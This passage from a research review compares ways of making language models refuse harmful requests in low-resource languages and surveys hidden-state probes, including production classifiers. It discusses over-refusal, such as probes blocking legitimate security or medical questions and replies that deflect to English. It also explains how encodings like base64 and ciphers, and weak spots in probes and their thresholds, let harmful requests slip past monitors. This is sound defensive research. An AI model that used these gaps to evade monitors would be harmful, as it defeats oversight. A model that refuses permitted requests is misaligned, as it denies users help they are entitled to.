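| Chinese | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 98.4 |
| Russian | 93.3 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Japanese | 92.2 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Arabic | 93.9 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 96.7 |
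| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 | 41.1 | 48.7 | 95.0 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 95.0 |

English training alone barely improved safety in Swahili, Pashto or Kurdish. With MLC, the safety rate exceeded 91% in every language. MLC also worked on smaller Qwen models, raising the average from 50% to 94% at 1.5 billion parameters. On MultiJail, the attack success rate against Qwen fell from 8.1% to 0.5% in five languages missing from the training data, though DPO alone had already reduced it to 3.6%. The five included Javanese, but Qwen was already fairly safe in most of them before training.

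The team applied the loss at the final layer by default. When they tried other layers of Qwen, safety improved with depth, which seems to contradict LASA's result that the middle is best. But the two methods use the layer differently. LASA needs a layer where harm already looks similar across languages, so that a classifier trained on three of them works on the rest. MLC makes the states themselves agree across languages, and later layers can undo that agreement unless it is imposed at the final layer.

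One result casts doubt on how much MLC depends on meaning. Bu and colleagues damaged 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short, adding irrelevant characters or inserting unrelated text. The average share of safe answers did not fall (96.6%, against 95.9% with clean translations). They take this as evidence that safety is a broad property that survives moderate noise, but Qwen may instead have partly learned to treat any text in an unfamiliar language with caution. Testing harmless requests in Swahili and Kurdish would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper contains no such test.

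### Editing the weights in one calculation

LASA and MLC both train the model over many small steps. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) instead use a formula to compute a change to the weights directly, and they edit only safety neurons. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer whose output depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A safety neuron is much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

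Multiplying the outputs of the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but some languages benefited more than others. High-resource languages tended to share more safety neurons with English than low-resource languages did. Amplifying neurons that a Bengali prompt hardly activates cannot help much, so the team changed what the neurons respond to.

For one layer, let W hold the weights of the safety neurons and let ΔW be the edit. Each row of X is the layer's input for a harmful prompt in a low-resource language, and each row of Y is the set of neuron outputs wanted for it, taken from the English version. The gap to close is D = Y − XW. Each row of X₀ is the input for a harmless prompt. The edit minimises the sum of three terms, where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries:

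‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖X₀ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term makes harmful prompts produce the English pattern. The second protects general ability by penalising changes the edit makes to the neurons' outputs on harmless prompts. Liang and colleagues call it a null-space constraint, but it is a penalty whose strength depends on γ, whereas a true constraint would require X₀ΔW to be exactly zero. The third term keeps the edit small. The edit's rank is also limited to at most r, which restricts it to a few directions.

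In the earlier two-number example, harmful Swahili prompts average 3.5 along the harmfulness direction and harmless ones average 1. Suppose the second number is 2 for both, and one neuron outputs the first number. The English target for harmful prompts is 6, so the neuron's output on harmful Swahili prompts is 2.5 too low. Adding (1, −0.5) to its weights raises its output on (3.5, 2) by 2.5 and leaves its output on (1, 2) unchanged. But the model uses the same weights for every language, so the output for an average harmless English prompt, at (2, 2), rises from 2 to 3, closer to the refusal threshold of 4. Harmless examples in one language therefore do not guarantee that harmless prompts in another will be unaffected.

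The solution takes a few lines of matrix algebra:

1. Compute Q = XᵀX + γX₀ᵀX₀ + λI, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Compute M = Q⁻¹XᵀD, the best edit with no limit on rank.
3. Factor Q as RᵀR, keep the r largest singular values of RM, and multiply the result by R⁻¹.

In practice the rank hardly mattered, and results on Llama-3.2-1B were similar for every value from 4 to 512.

The tests used 313 harmful requests machine-translated from English into seven other languages. The edit used different prompts in the same eight languages, so the results do not show whether it works in a new language. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in Bengali and Hebrew for the edit and for MPO, a method that trains on safe and unsafe answers in several languages.

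| Model | Language | Before (%) | Edit (%) | MPO (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Bengali | 57.2 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hebrew | 34.8 | 36.7 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Bengali | 35.1 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hebrew | 12.5 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Bengali | 50.2 | 35.8 | 21.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Hebrew | 31.9 | 13.1 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
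| Qwen2.5-7B | Bengali | 31.3 | 19.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hebrew | 15.3 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.5 |

The edit gives a modest improvement and takes very little computation. On Qwen2.5-7B it removed about 40% of the unsafe Bengali answers, whereas MPO removed about three-quarters. Hebrew results got slightly worse on both Llama models. The edit may work best when added to training, since the combination did at least as well as either method alone in every row.

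Removing the protective term when training Llama-3.2-1B barely changed attack success (17.3%, compared with 17.5% with the term), but it lowered the score on MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics, from 18.4% to 11.0%. With the term in place, Qwen2.5-7B lost less than half a point in both mathematics and general knowledge, while Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points in general knowledge. Here too, nobody counted refusals of harmless requests.

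*One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea through training. The team looked for safety neurons in models that accept images as well as text, and kept those that responded to both harmful images and harmful text, in English and at least one other language. Switching these neurons off in a Qwen model raised attack success on text-based risks from 19.6% to 51.0% and barely changed the model's general ability. The team then trained only these neurons, about 0.03% of the parameters, using English data. Attack success in ten languages fell to 6.9%, compared with 9.3% when they trained every parameter and 12.4% when they trained the same number of random neurons. Training random neurons produced more than half of the gain, so careful selection helps but does not account for all of it.

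In four languages without any training data, tuning the shared neurons beat MLC on all three models tested, for example by 8.5% to 14.6% on Qwen. But all ten languages are fairly well resourced. Shi and colleagues did count refusals of harmless requests, using 218 questions about images. Refusals rose from 4 to 20 in Gemma but barely changed in Qwen, from 15 to 14. This side effect evidently depends on the model, so it is harder to excuse the other papers for not reporting it.

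### Can training on text do as well?

The case for working on hidden states rests on the claim that training on text does not generalise beyond the languages it covers. MPO, the usual comparison, trains on text. For each prompt, it takes a safe and an unsafe answer and measures how strongly the model prefers the safe one. This reward gap tends to be larger in English, so MPO trains the model until the gap in every other language matches the English one. It also adds a term to preserve existing abilities. MPO needs both answers in every language it trains on.

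MPO's performance depends heavily on which languages it is trained on. In the LASA experiments, MPO training used only English, Chinese and Korean, and Qwen2.5-7B still failed on 46% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail. This is a fair test of transfer to new languages, but it leaves out the Swahili data that MPO is meant to use.

Self-distillation needs no answers to train on. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student receives only a harmful prompt in a language such as Bengali. The teacher receives the Bengali prompt, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, so it learns to respond to the Bengali prompt as it would if it also had the English version.

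At each token t of an answer, the loss is a weight times the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The weight is the product of two factors:

wₜ = (1 − Hₜ / log K) × (1 − pₜ)

Hₜ measures the teacher's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities over its K = 32 most likely tokens, and pₜ is the student's probability for the teacher's top token. If the teacher gives "cannot" a probability near 1 and the student gives it 0.1, the weight is about 0.9, and it falls towards zero as the student's probability approaches 1. The weights, which are then rescaled within each answer, focus training on the words that determine whether the model refuses.

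Qin and colleagues trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. In Swahili, which was not used in training, Llama-3-8B's failure rate on MultiJail fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, and its average over ten languages fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. With MPO, the Swahili rate was 14.9% and the average was 11.8%. General knowledge scores did not change. Text-level training can therefore transfer to a new low-resource language on at least some models, without a classifier or any direct constraint on hidden states.

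The English prompt and the instruction to reason in English were both necessary. With only one of them, the average failure rate was 7% to 8%, and the general knowledge score dropped by at least 13 points. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal instead was worse still, which suggests that copying refusals works less well than learning when to refuse. Failures stayed at 11.6%, and the general knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

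Steering worked much less well in the same paper than in the PolyRefuse experiments. Qin and colleagues steered the models along a shared refusal direction, following Wang and colleagues, and found almost no effect. Llama-3-8B's average failure rate went from 21.2% to 22.4%. Steering at a different layer or with less strength could explain the discrepancy, which shows how much steering depends on its settings.

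### One model, three scores

Three of these papers tested the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, in Swahili on the same benchmark, MultiJail. Their results are too far apart to combine.

| Paper | Before training (%) | MPO (%) | The paper's own method (%) | Answers that make no sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues | 30.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 (MLC) | Apparently not counted as failures |
| Yang and colleagues | 56.0 | 46.0 | 13.0 (LASA) | No separate category |
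| Qin and colleagues | 99.0 | 56.5 | 33.3 (self-distillation) | Counted as failures |

Most of the difference in the first column probably comes from how each judge treats garbled answers, which Qwen often produces in Swahili. Qin and colleagues report that after self-distillation, Qwen3-8B still had a Swahili failure rate of 63.8%, made up of 6.7% harmful answers and 57.1% invalid ones. Such a model would be of little use to someone writing in a low-resource language, but it would rarely give them harmful answers.

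MPO's score of 0.3%, for example, probably came from answers that were mostly nonsense. The score implies that the model is almost perfectly safe, but Bu and colleagues found that only 4.4% of its Swahili answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were safe. A model's safety is unlikely to differ that much between two sets of harmful requests. It is more likely that one judge ignored the nonsense and the other marked it down. MLC did well with both judges, so nonsense answers cannot explain its gain in Swahili.

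No one has compared LASA, MLC and sparse weight editing using the same judge. Of the three, LASA has the best evidence for transfer to a low-resource language missing from training, because it was tested on Swahili without any Swahili training data. MLC's reported Swahili results are stronger, but its training included translated Swahili prompts.

### What pulling languages towards English loses

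MLC made the model's responses to harmful Swahili prompts safe partly by making it worse at Swahili. Bu and colleagues report that after training, Qwen often replied to low-resource prompts in English. Asked in Swahili which country should be bombed, it said the question seemed to be in Swahili and asked for it in English or another language. A judge counts this reply as safe, but someone asking for medical advice in Swahili might get the same one. English-only training on RefusEU had a similar effect on the smaller Llama model.

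Qwen also lost some general ability outside English. Its average on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while its English score stayed at 76%. Gemma's average rose from 49.3% to 54.6%, perhaps because it is a stronger multilingual model. Aligning the languages more forcefully did more damage. Replacing the singular-value loss with one that directly maximises the similarity of every pair of languages raised safety by two points but lowered Qwen's multilingual score to 45.9%. Noisy translations also lowered the score, to 45.8% when 30% of the sentences were damaged.

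Applying the loss in the middle-to-late layers, or lowering its weight at the final layer from 0.8 to between 0.2 and 0.4, improved Qwen's multilingual score but made the model somewhat less safe. LASA avoids much of the problem because it reads the shared layer without forcing the languages' representations to be more alike, and its note instructs the model to answer in the user's language.

English is also an imperfect reference. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B was less safe in English than after translation. Training the model to match its English behavior in other languages, without first fixing English, could make those languages less safe. Needless refusals in English would spread in the same way. Another language can serve as the reference. Qin and colleagues used Chinese for Qwen3-8B and cut the average failure rate from 21.7% to 11.8%, compared with 10.0% when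 they used English.

These experiments are least able to detect whether a model has lost local ideas of harm. Most of the training and test prompts were originally written in English, so a method that copies English judgements will score well on them. A Swahili phrase that incites violence only in the context of a Kenyan election may have a harmless English translation, and a consistency loss would then train the model to treat the original as harmless too. The locally written prompts in IndoSafety could help test for this, but none of the papers on LASA, MLC and weight editing used them.

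## Can a probe on hidden states detect harmful requests in any language?

The few-shot latent gate and LASA each use a probe to classify hidden states. A probe can also work as a defence by itself, without steering or retraining the model. Probes catch most openly harmful requests in dozens of languages, including some missing from their training data. In low-resource languages, however, they are much worse at distinguishing a harmful request from a harmless one that uses similar words.

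### How a probe works

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a typical probe. They ran labelled harmful and harmless prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and saved the final layer's hidden state for the last token of each prompt, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network, with 0.16% as many parameters as Llama, to predict the label from that list, leaving Llama itself unchanged. The probe's F1 score was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. The WildJailbreak test contained no jailbreaks, because Khatri and colleagues used only that dataset's plainly worded prompts.

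Many probes are simpler. A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a probability p that the prompt is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀh + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones. The weights define a direction, and wᵀh is the hidden state's score along it, much like a score along the harmfulness direction. In the earlier two-number example, w = (1,0) and b = −4 give p = 0.88 for the average harmful English prompt (6,2) and p = 0.12 for the average harmless one (2,2).

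A probe also needs a rule for which tokens to read. The last token is a common choice because its hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. An average over all tokens uses more of the hidden states, but it can hide a short harmful passage. If a prompt contains 990 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1 and a ten-token harmful request whose tokens each score 5, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. Taking the highest score, 5, would reveal the request, but this rule causes more false alarms on long prompts because each extra token is another chance for a high score by accident.

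Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this trade-off in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts containing up to a million tokens of code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Harmless security questions flagged (%) |
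|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

The last design, which the team chose for further experiments, did well on both kinds of long prompt.

A system can respond to a flag by refusing the request, stopping a reply partway through or steering the model towards refusal. It can also escalate the request to a slower, more accurate classifier. If a flag leads straight to a refusal, each false alarm denies a user an answer, so the threshold has to be fairly high. The threshold can be lower when a flag only triggers a second check, because a false alarm then uses only some extra computation.

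### OMNIGuard

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a probe for many languages at once. Like LASA, OMNIGuard looks for a layer where a sentence and its translation have similar hidden states. Verma and colleagues ran English sentences and their translations through Llama-3.3-70B and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence. If eᵢ is the result for the i-th English sentence and lᵢ the result for its translation, the score of a layer is:

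U-Score = (average of cos(eᵢ, lᵢ)) − (average of cos(eᵢ, lⱼ) for i ≠ j)

Here cos is cosine similarity. The first average covers pairs of sentences that are translations of each other, and the second covers pairs that are not. Subtracting the second corrects for layers that make all sentences look alike. If translations have an average similarity of 0.95 at some layer and unrelated sentences have 0.90, the U-Score is only 0.05. A layer with averages of 0.80 and 0.30 scores 0.50 and is much more useful.

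The U-Score for natural languages was highest at layer 57 of 81, about 70% of the way through the model. This is slightly deeper than the layers that LASA's formula picked in smaller models.

The probe is a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 English examples, half harmful and half harmless, into 52 other natural languages and 20 ciphers. They trained the probe on 29 of the natural languages and eight of the ciphers. The 24 natural languages they held out include Zulu, Amharic, Lao and Welsh.

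OMNIGuard's accuracy averaged 86.2% over the 53 natural languages. It was almost as high in low-resource languages (85.6%) as in high-resource languages (88.3%), but lower on ciphers. On seven English benchmarks translated into every language and cipher, accuracy averaged 84.9% overall and 81.9% for the languages and ciphers missing from training, so the probe loses only a little accuracy on new languages.

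Most of these figures, however, measure only recall, the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches. Another classifier in the same comparison flagged almost no prompts and scored below 1% on nine of the 13 test sets, so those nine must contain almost entirely harmful prompts. OMNIGuard scored 87% to 95% on them, but a probe that flagged every prompt would score about 100%.

The other four sets mix toxic and harmless text, and OMNIGuard's accuracy on them was between 69% and 77%. On the Ukrainian set, about half of which is harmless, it was 73.1%. If the probe caught 85% of the toxic posts in that set, it would have flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. The four sets are the paper's only evidence about false alarms in languages other than English, but they are only a rough guide to how the probe would treat ordinary users, because they contain tweets and online comments rather than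 requests to a chatbot.

Verma and colleagues also used these four sets to compare layers. Average accuracy was 73.4% at layer 57, 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. Layer 57 may not be the best, since they tested only three others, but the result supports reading a layer where translations look similar. It is also consistent with LASA's finding that a classifier works poorly at the end of the network.

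Detection depended partly on how well the model handled the language. Verma and colleagues tested how well Llama-3.3-70B classified short texts as positive or negative in each language and cipher. OMNIGuard generally detected harm better where the model scored higher. This is reassuring for defenders, since attacks also tend to fail in languages the model cannot process.

In some cases, however, OMNIGuard was fairly accurate even when the model was close to guessing on the positive-or-negative task. Perhaps the model recognises a few dangerous words but not the tone of a sentence. Alternatively, the probe may have learned to flag unfamiliar text, which would score well on benchmarks with no harmless prompts.

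As with the few-shot gate, a probe may need its threshold reset for each language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts were often enough to improve the threshold. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, which a probe cannot raise by flagging everything. On MultiJail, the best probe on Gemma reached 93.3%, while a probe on Llama reached only 76.5% after calibration on one example.

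### Do probes detect harm or wording?

A probe can score well without detecting harm if its harmful and harmless examples differ in some simpler way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in English in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from one of two datasets. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on new prompts from the same datasets. But the probes caught only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections they had not seen.

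Three further experiments suggest what the probes had learned:

- **Word counts.** A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets. The wording of the prompts was therefore almost enough to separate the two groups.
- **Harmless copies.** The team had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On AdvBench, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 20.6% of these copies as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the same copies, it recognised 96.0%.
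- **Alarming words.** The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

The models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three of them classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly in four ordinary datasets, two harmful and two harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to detect it. The comparison is not quite fair, because they did not report how the models classified the harmless copies that the probes had misclassified.

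The collapse on new datasets also depends on how the probe is built. OMNIGuard was not trained on AdvBench or HarmBench either, yet it caught 86.6% and 89.1% of their prompts, averaged over all languages and ciphers. It used a larger model, a different layer and more varied examples. These results show that probes can carry over to new datasets, but not that OMNIGuard detects harm itself, since it may also flag too many harmless prompts.

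David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, responded in part to this criticism by asking the model itself whether the input is malicious. Their system adds a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to label the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the added text so that it does not affect the reply.

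They trained the probes on a collection of datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. Across nine datasets containing malicious prompts, the instruction raised AUROC by an average of 0.038 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.032 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 for Qwen3.5-9B, which had little room to improve. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean didn't improve AUROC for Llama but improved it slightly for Gemma.

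The meaningless labels worked, which suggests that the benefit comes from asking the model to classify, not from words such as "malicious" in the instruction. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. They report results by model and dataset, not by language, so it is unclear whether the instruction would help in Swahili.

A probe can rank prompts fairly well and still be unusable as a filter. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 70 pairs of English requests. Both requests in a pair were on the same topic, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as spreading malware versus analysing it. The probes used the difference between the mean hidden states of AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, with a threshold set to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

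On AdvBench requests and safe XSTest prompts, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.996 for all five models. On the matched pairs, it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones (69 of 70 for Llama). Choosing a new threshold using matched pairs still left an average error rate of 23% to 33%.

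Schwarz's probes rarely blocked safe XSTest prompts, although those prompts caused many false alarms for Wang and colleagues. The two teams used different training data, layers and thresholds, so XSTest may be harder for some probes than for others. XSTest prompts often use a violent word innocently, whereas the legitimate requests in the matched pairs are about dangerous subjects. A probe that passes XSTest may therefore still block a security researcher's legitimate request.

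The problem comes at least partly from the training data. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, the probes distinguished harmful requests from legitimate ones in all three models tested. The hidden states therefore contained the distinction, but the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had not learned to use it.

### Harmless look-alikes in other languages

If probes rely partly on wording, high scores in low-resource languages may overstate how well they detect harm. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda tested for this reliance with two sets of prompts. The easy set pairs AdvBench requests with everyday Alpaca instructions. The hard set comes from XSTest and contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful prompts that resemble them. (The paper once calls those 200 prompts safe, apparently by mistake.) Prompt length alone separated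 harmful from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy set but 0.534 on the hard one, so the hard set offers fewer shortcuts.

For each set, Balani and Panda trained linear probes on the English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. They chose the layer that worked best in English. The table shows the average AUROC for each group of languages.

| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B: easy | Qwen2.5-7B: hard | Aya-Expanse-8B: easy | Aya-Expanse-8B: hard |
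|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| High-resource (French, Spanish, Mandarin) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Mid-resource (Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi) | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Low-resource (Swahili, Telugu, Amharic) | 0.989 | 0.713 | 0.957 | 0.706 |

On the easy set, the probes work almost perfectly in every language. On the hard set, they work well in high- and mid-resource languages but much less well in low-resource ones. On Qwen, they scored 0.79 in both Swahili and Telugu, which means the harmless prompt gets a higher score than the harmful one in about one pair out of five. In Amharic, they scored 0.56 on Qwen and 0.55 on Aya, which is close to guessing.

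Training on English look-alikes is therefore not enough to protect speakers of low-resource languages from false alarms. The probes learned to separate the hard prompts in English, as their scores show, but much of what they learned did not carry over to Swahili, Telugu or Amharic.

Bad translation is one possible reason. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, about 68 out of 100, yet on Qwen the AUROC fell between the two sets by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Translation quality therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the same system translated in both directions, which could have hidden some errors. Amharic had the worst translations and the largest drop, so its result is the least certain.

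The way models split text into tokens may also explain why AUROC fell more in some languages. Qwen used 8.2 tokens of Telugu for each word of the English original, compared with 1.1 tokens of Mandarin. Languages split into more tokens tended to lose more AUROC, but Hindi lost only 0.069 even though Qwen split it about as finely as Amharic. The study's nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of having little training data.

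These results weaken the evidence from Aziz and colleagues, which also relied on easy comparisons. Balani and Panda go further and argue that the representation of harm itself degrades. That conclusion is too strong, for three reasons:

- **The harmful prompts changed too.** The hard set replaces AdvBench's blatant requests with XSTest's subtler ones, so some of the drop may come from harmful prompts that are harder to recognise.
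- **The probes learned only from English.** The probes that Ifebi and colleagues trained in each language on matched pairs worked well in Swahili on the same two models. Some of the signal that an English-trained probe misses is therefore still there.
- **The probes may have read refusal instead of harm.** Balani and Panda took the last token after adding the text that opens the model's reply, the position where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. Low scores there may partly reflect how seldom the model refuses in a language.

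An AUROC of 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu is still consistent with Aziz and colleagues' modest claim that some information about harm remains in the hidden states. The new results give much less reason to expect a usable signal in Amharic.

Defenders should train the probe and set its threshold using harmless prompts in the target language that resemble harmful ones. A few everyday Swahili requests may be enough to calibrate a probe that performs well on other everyday requests, but they would not show how often it blocks a Swahili-speaking nurse who asks about overdoses.

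### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both combine probes with a larger classifier to look for dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the hidden states from every layer while the model processes the request and writes its reply. Using all the layers worked better than using fewer. The system smooths the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token does not trigger it.

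If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to detect such content. It then combines the two scores, where z is each classifier's output before it becomes a probability:

final score = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(Haiku)

The combination works well partly because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated. That many false alarms from the probe would be unacceptable without a second check. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight test questions.

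The Google system studied by Kramár and colleagues reads only the request and scores it with a probe. It treats prompts with very low scores as harmless and those with very high scores as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model. When that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending it 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Although the probe's training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, the probe still flagged 6.7% of new ones, about ten times its false alarm rate on ordinary coding requests. The team says its findings informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini.

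Neither company breaks down its main results by language. Swahili and Amharic probably make up a tiny share of traffic, so the refusal rate in those languages could be high even if the overall rate is low. The results also don't show whether testers tried low-resource languages.

Escalation also helps only with false alarms, which the larger classifier can overrule. Harmful requests that the probe scores as safe never reach that classifier. If harmful prompts in low-resource languages score lower in Claude and Gemini, as they do in the open models, a threshold that works in English would let more of them through.

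Smoothing could also work less well in some languages, because a ten-token window covers several words of English but, with a tokeniser like Qwen's, little more than one word of Telugu. A probe designed around short English phrases may then have too little text in each window to classify the request.

A lower threshold for low-resource languages would send more of their requests to the larger classifier. This should add little computation, since those languages probably make up a small share of traffic. The lower threshold would help only if the system could reliably identify the language and the larger classifier could recognise harmful requests in that language.

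## Do these defences work on ciphers and other encodings?

Defences that read or change hidden states are less reliable on encoded requests than on translated ones. A model learns Swahili words much as it learns English ones and can connect both to the same meanings. It has to work out the meaning of a base64 string or a substitution cipher step by step, and it may start to reply before it has finished. The prompt's hidden states may then not represent the harmful meaning that a probe or a gate needs to detect.

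Several probes score highly on ciphers, but almost none of those tests included harmless encoded prompts, so the probes may have learned to flag anything that looks encoded. Results are more convincing for a method that removes weights a model uses to write harmful answers, which doesn't require recognising the request. It cut harmful replies to base64 prompts from 20.9% to 2.0% in one model.

### When does the model work out the meaning?

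A model with 32 layers has 32 steps to process each token of a prompt. For an English prompt, the early layers put words together and the middle layers represent what the request means. An encoded request must be decoded first. With a letter-substitution cipher, for example, the model must replace each letter and group the letters into words before it can interpret the sentence.

Suppose that in a 32-layer model, the signal of harm forms by layer 12 for an English prompt, and a component at layer 13 uses it to start a refusal. If the prompt is encoded and decoding takes another 12 layers, the signal forms at layer 24, too late for that component and for a probe at layer 14. If decoding takes 40 layers, the signal never forms while the model reads the prompt. But the model can still decode the request by writing it out, because each token it writes becomes new input and passes through all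 32 layers. It can then answer the decoded request.

There are therefore three cases:

- The model cannot decode the request. It replies with nonsense or a wrong guess, so there is little risk even without a defence.
- The model decodes the request while reading it. The prompt's hidden states contain a signal of harm, perhaps in later layers than usual, and a probe or steering could use it.
- The model decodes the request while answering. The prompt's hidden states show little more than that the text is in code. A defence must either keep reading hidden states as the model writes or make the model less able to write a harmful answer.

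Some models can decode an encoding that others cannot. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on two simple encodings. None of the three could decode ROT13, which shifts every letter by 13 places. Llama-3.1-8B could not decode base64 either, but Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B sometimes could. A defence tested on Llama with base64 would have appeared to stop every attack even if it did nothing, because the model could not decode the requests.

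### OMNIGuard on 20 ciphers

OMNIGuard, the multilingual probe on Llama-3.3-70B, averaged 73.1% accuracy on 20 ciphers, compared with 86.2% on natural languages. Its U-Score, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of translations are, was also much lower for ciphers. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that the model fails to represent what enciphered sentences mean.

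Fourteen of the 20 ciphers are variants of one method, which shifts every letter by between one and seven places, forwards or backwards. The others include base64, hexadecimal and spellings that swap letters for similar-looking digits. The probe's training data included six of the shifts. The other eight were among the 12 ciphers held out for testing, so most of the test ciphers were closely related to ones in the training data.

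The paper's appendix gives only one average across all the ciphers, but it compares OMNIGuard with separate guard models. Five of those models are shown here with their accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| AegisGuard (Defensive) | 88.1 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
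| PolyGuard | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard | 81.4 | 43.5 | 16.5 |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | 14.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As in the natural-language tests, most of the texts are harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged almost nothing and scored 14%, so flagging everything would score about 86%. Flagging 82% of texts at random would score 73%. OMNIGuard's average is therefore no evidence that it can tell harmful enciphered text from harmless. AegisGuard's higher score is close to the score for flagging everything. PolyGuard and WildGuard let nearly all enciphered text through.

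The 73.1% figure may also be wrong. Verma and colleagues report an average of 84.9% over all 73 languages and ciphers. Since the average for the 53 natural languages is 86.2%, the ciphers would have to average about 81%.

Another experiment tested requests hidden inside short Python programs, for example as items in a list. A version of OMNIGuard trained only on ordinary English was about 50% accurate on these, no better than guessing. With fewer than five examples of the new format, it reached nearly 100%. But the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless texts were online comments, so OMNIGuard may only have learned to tell instructions from comments.

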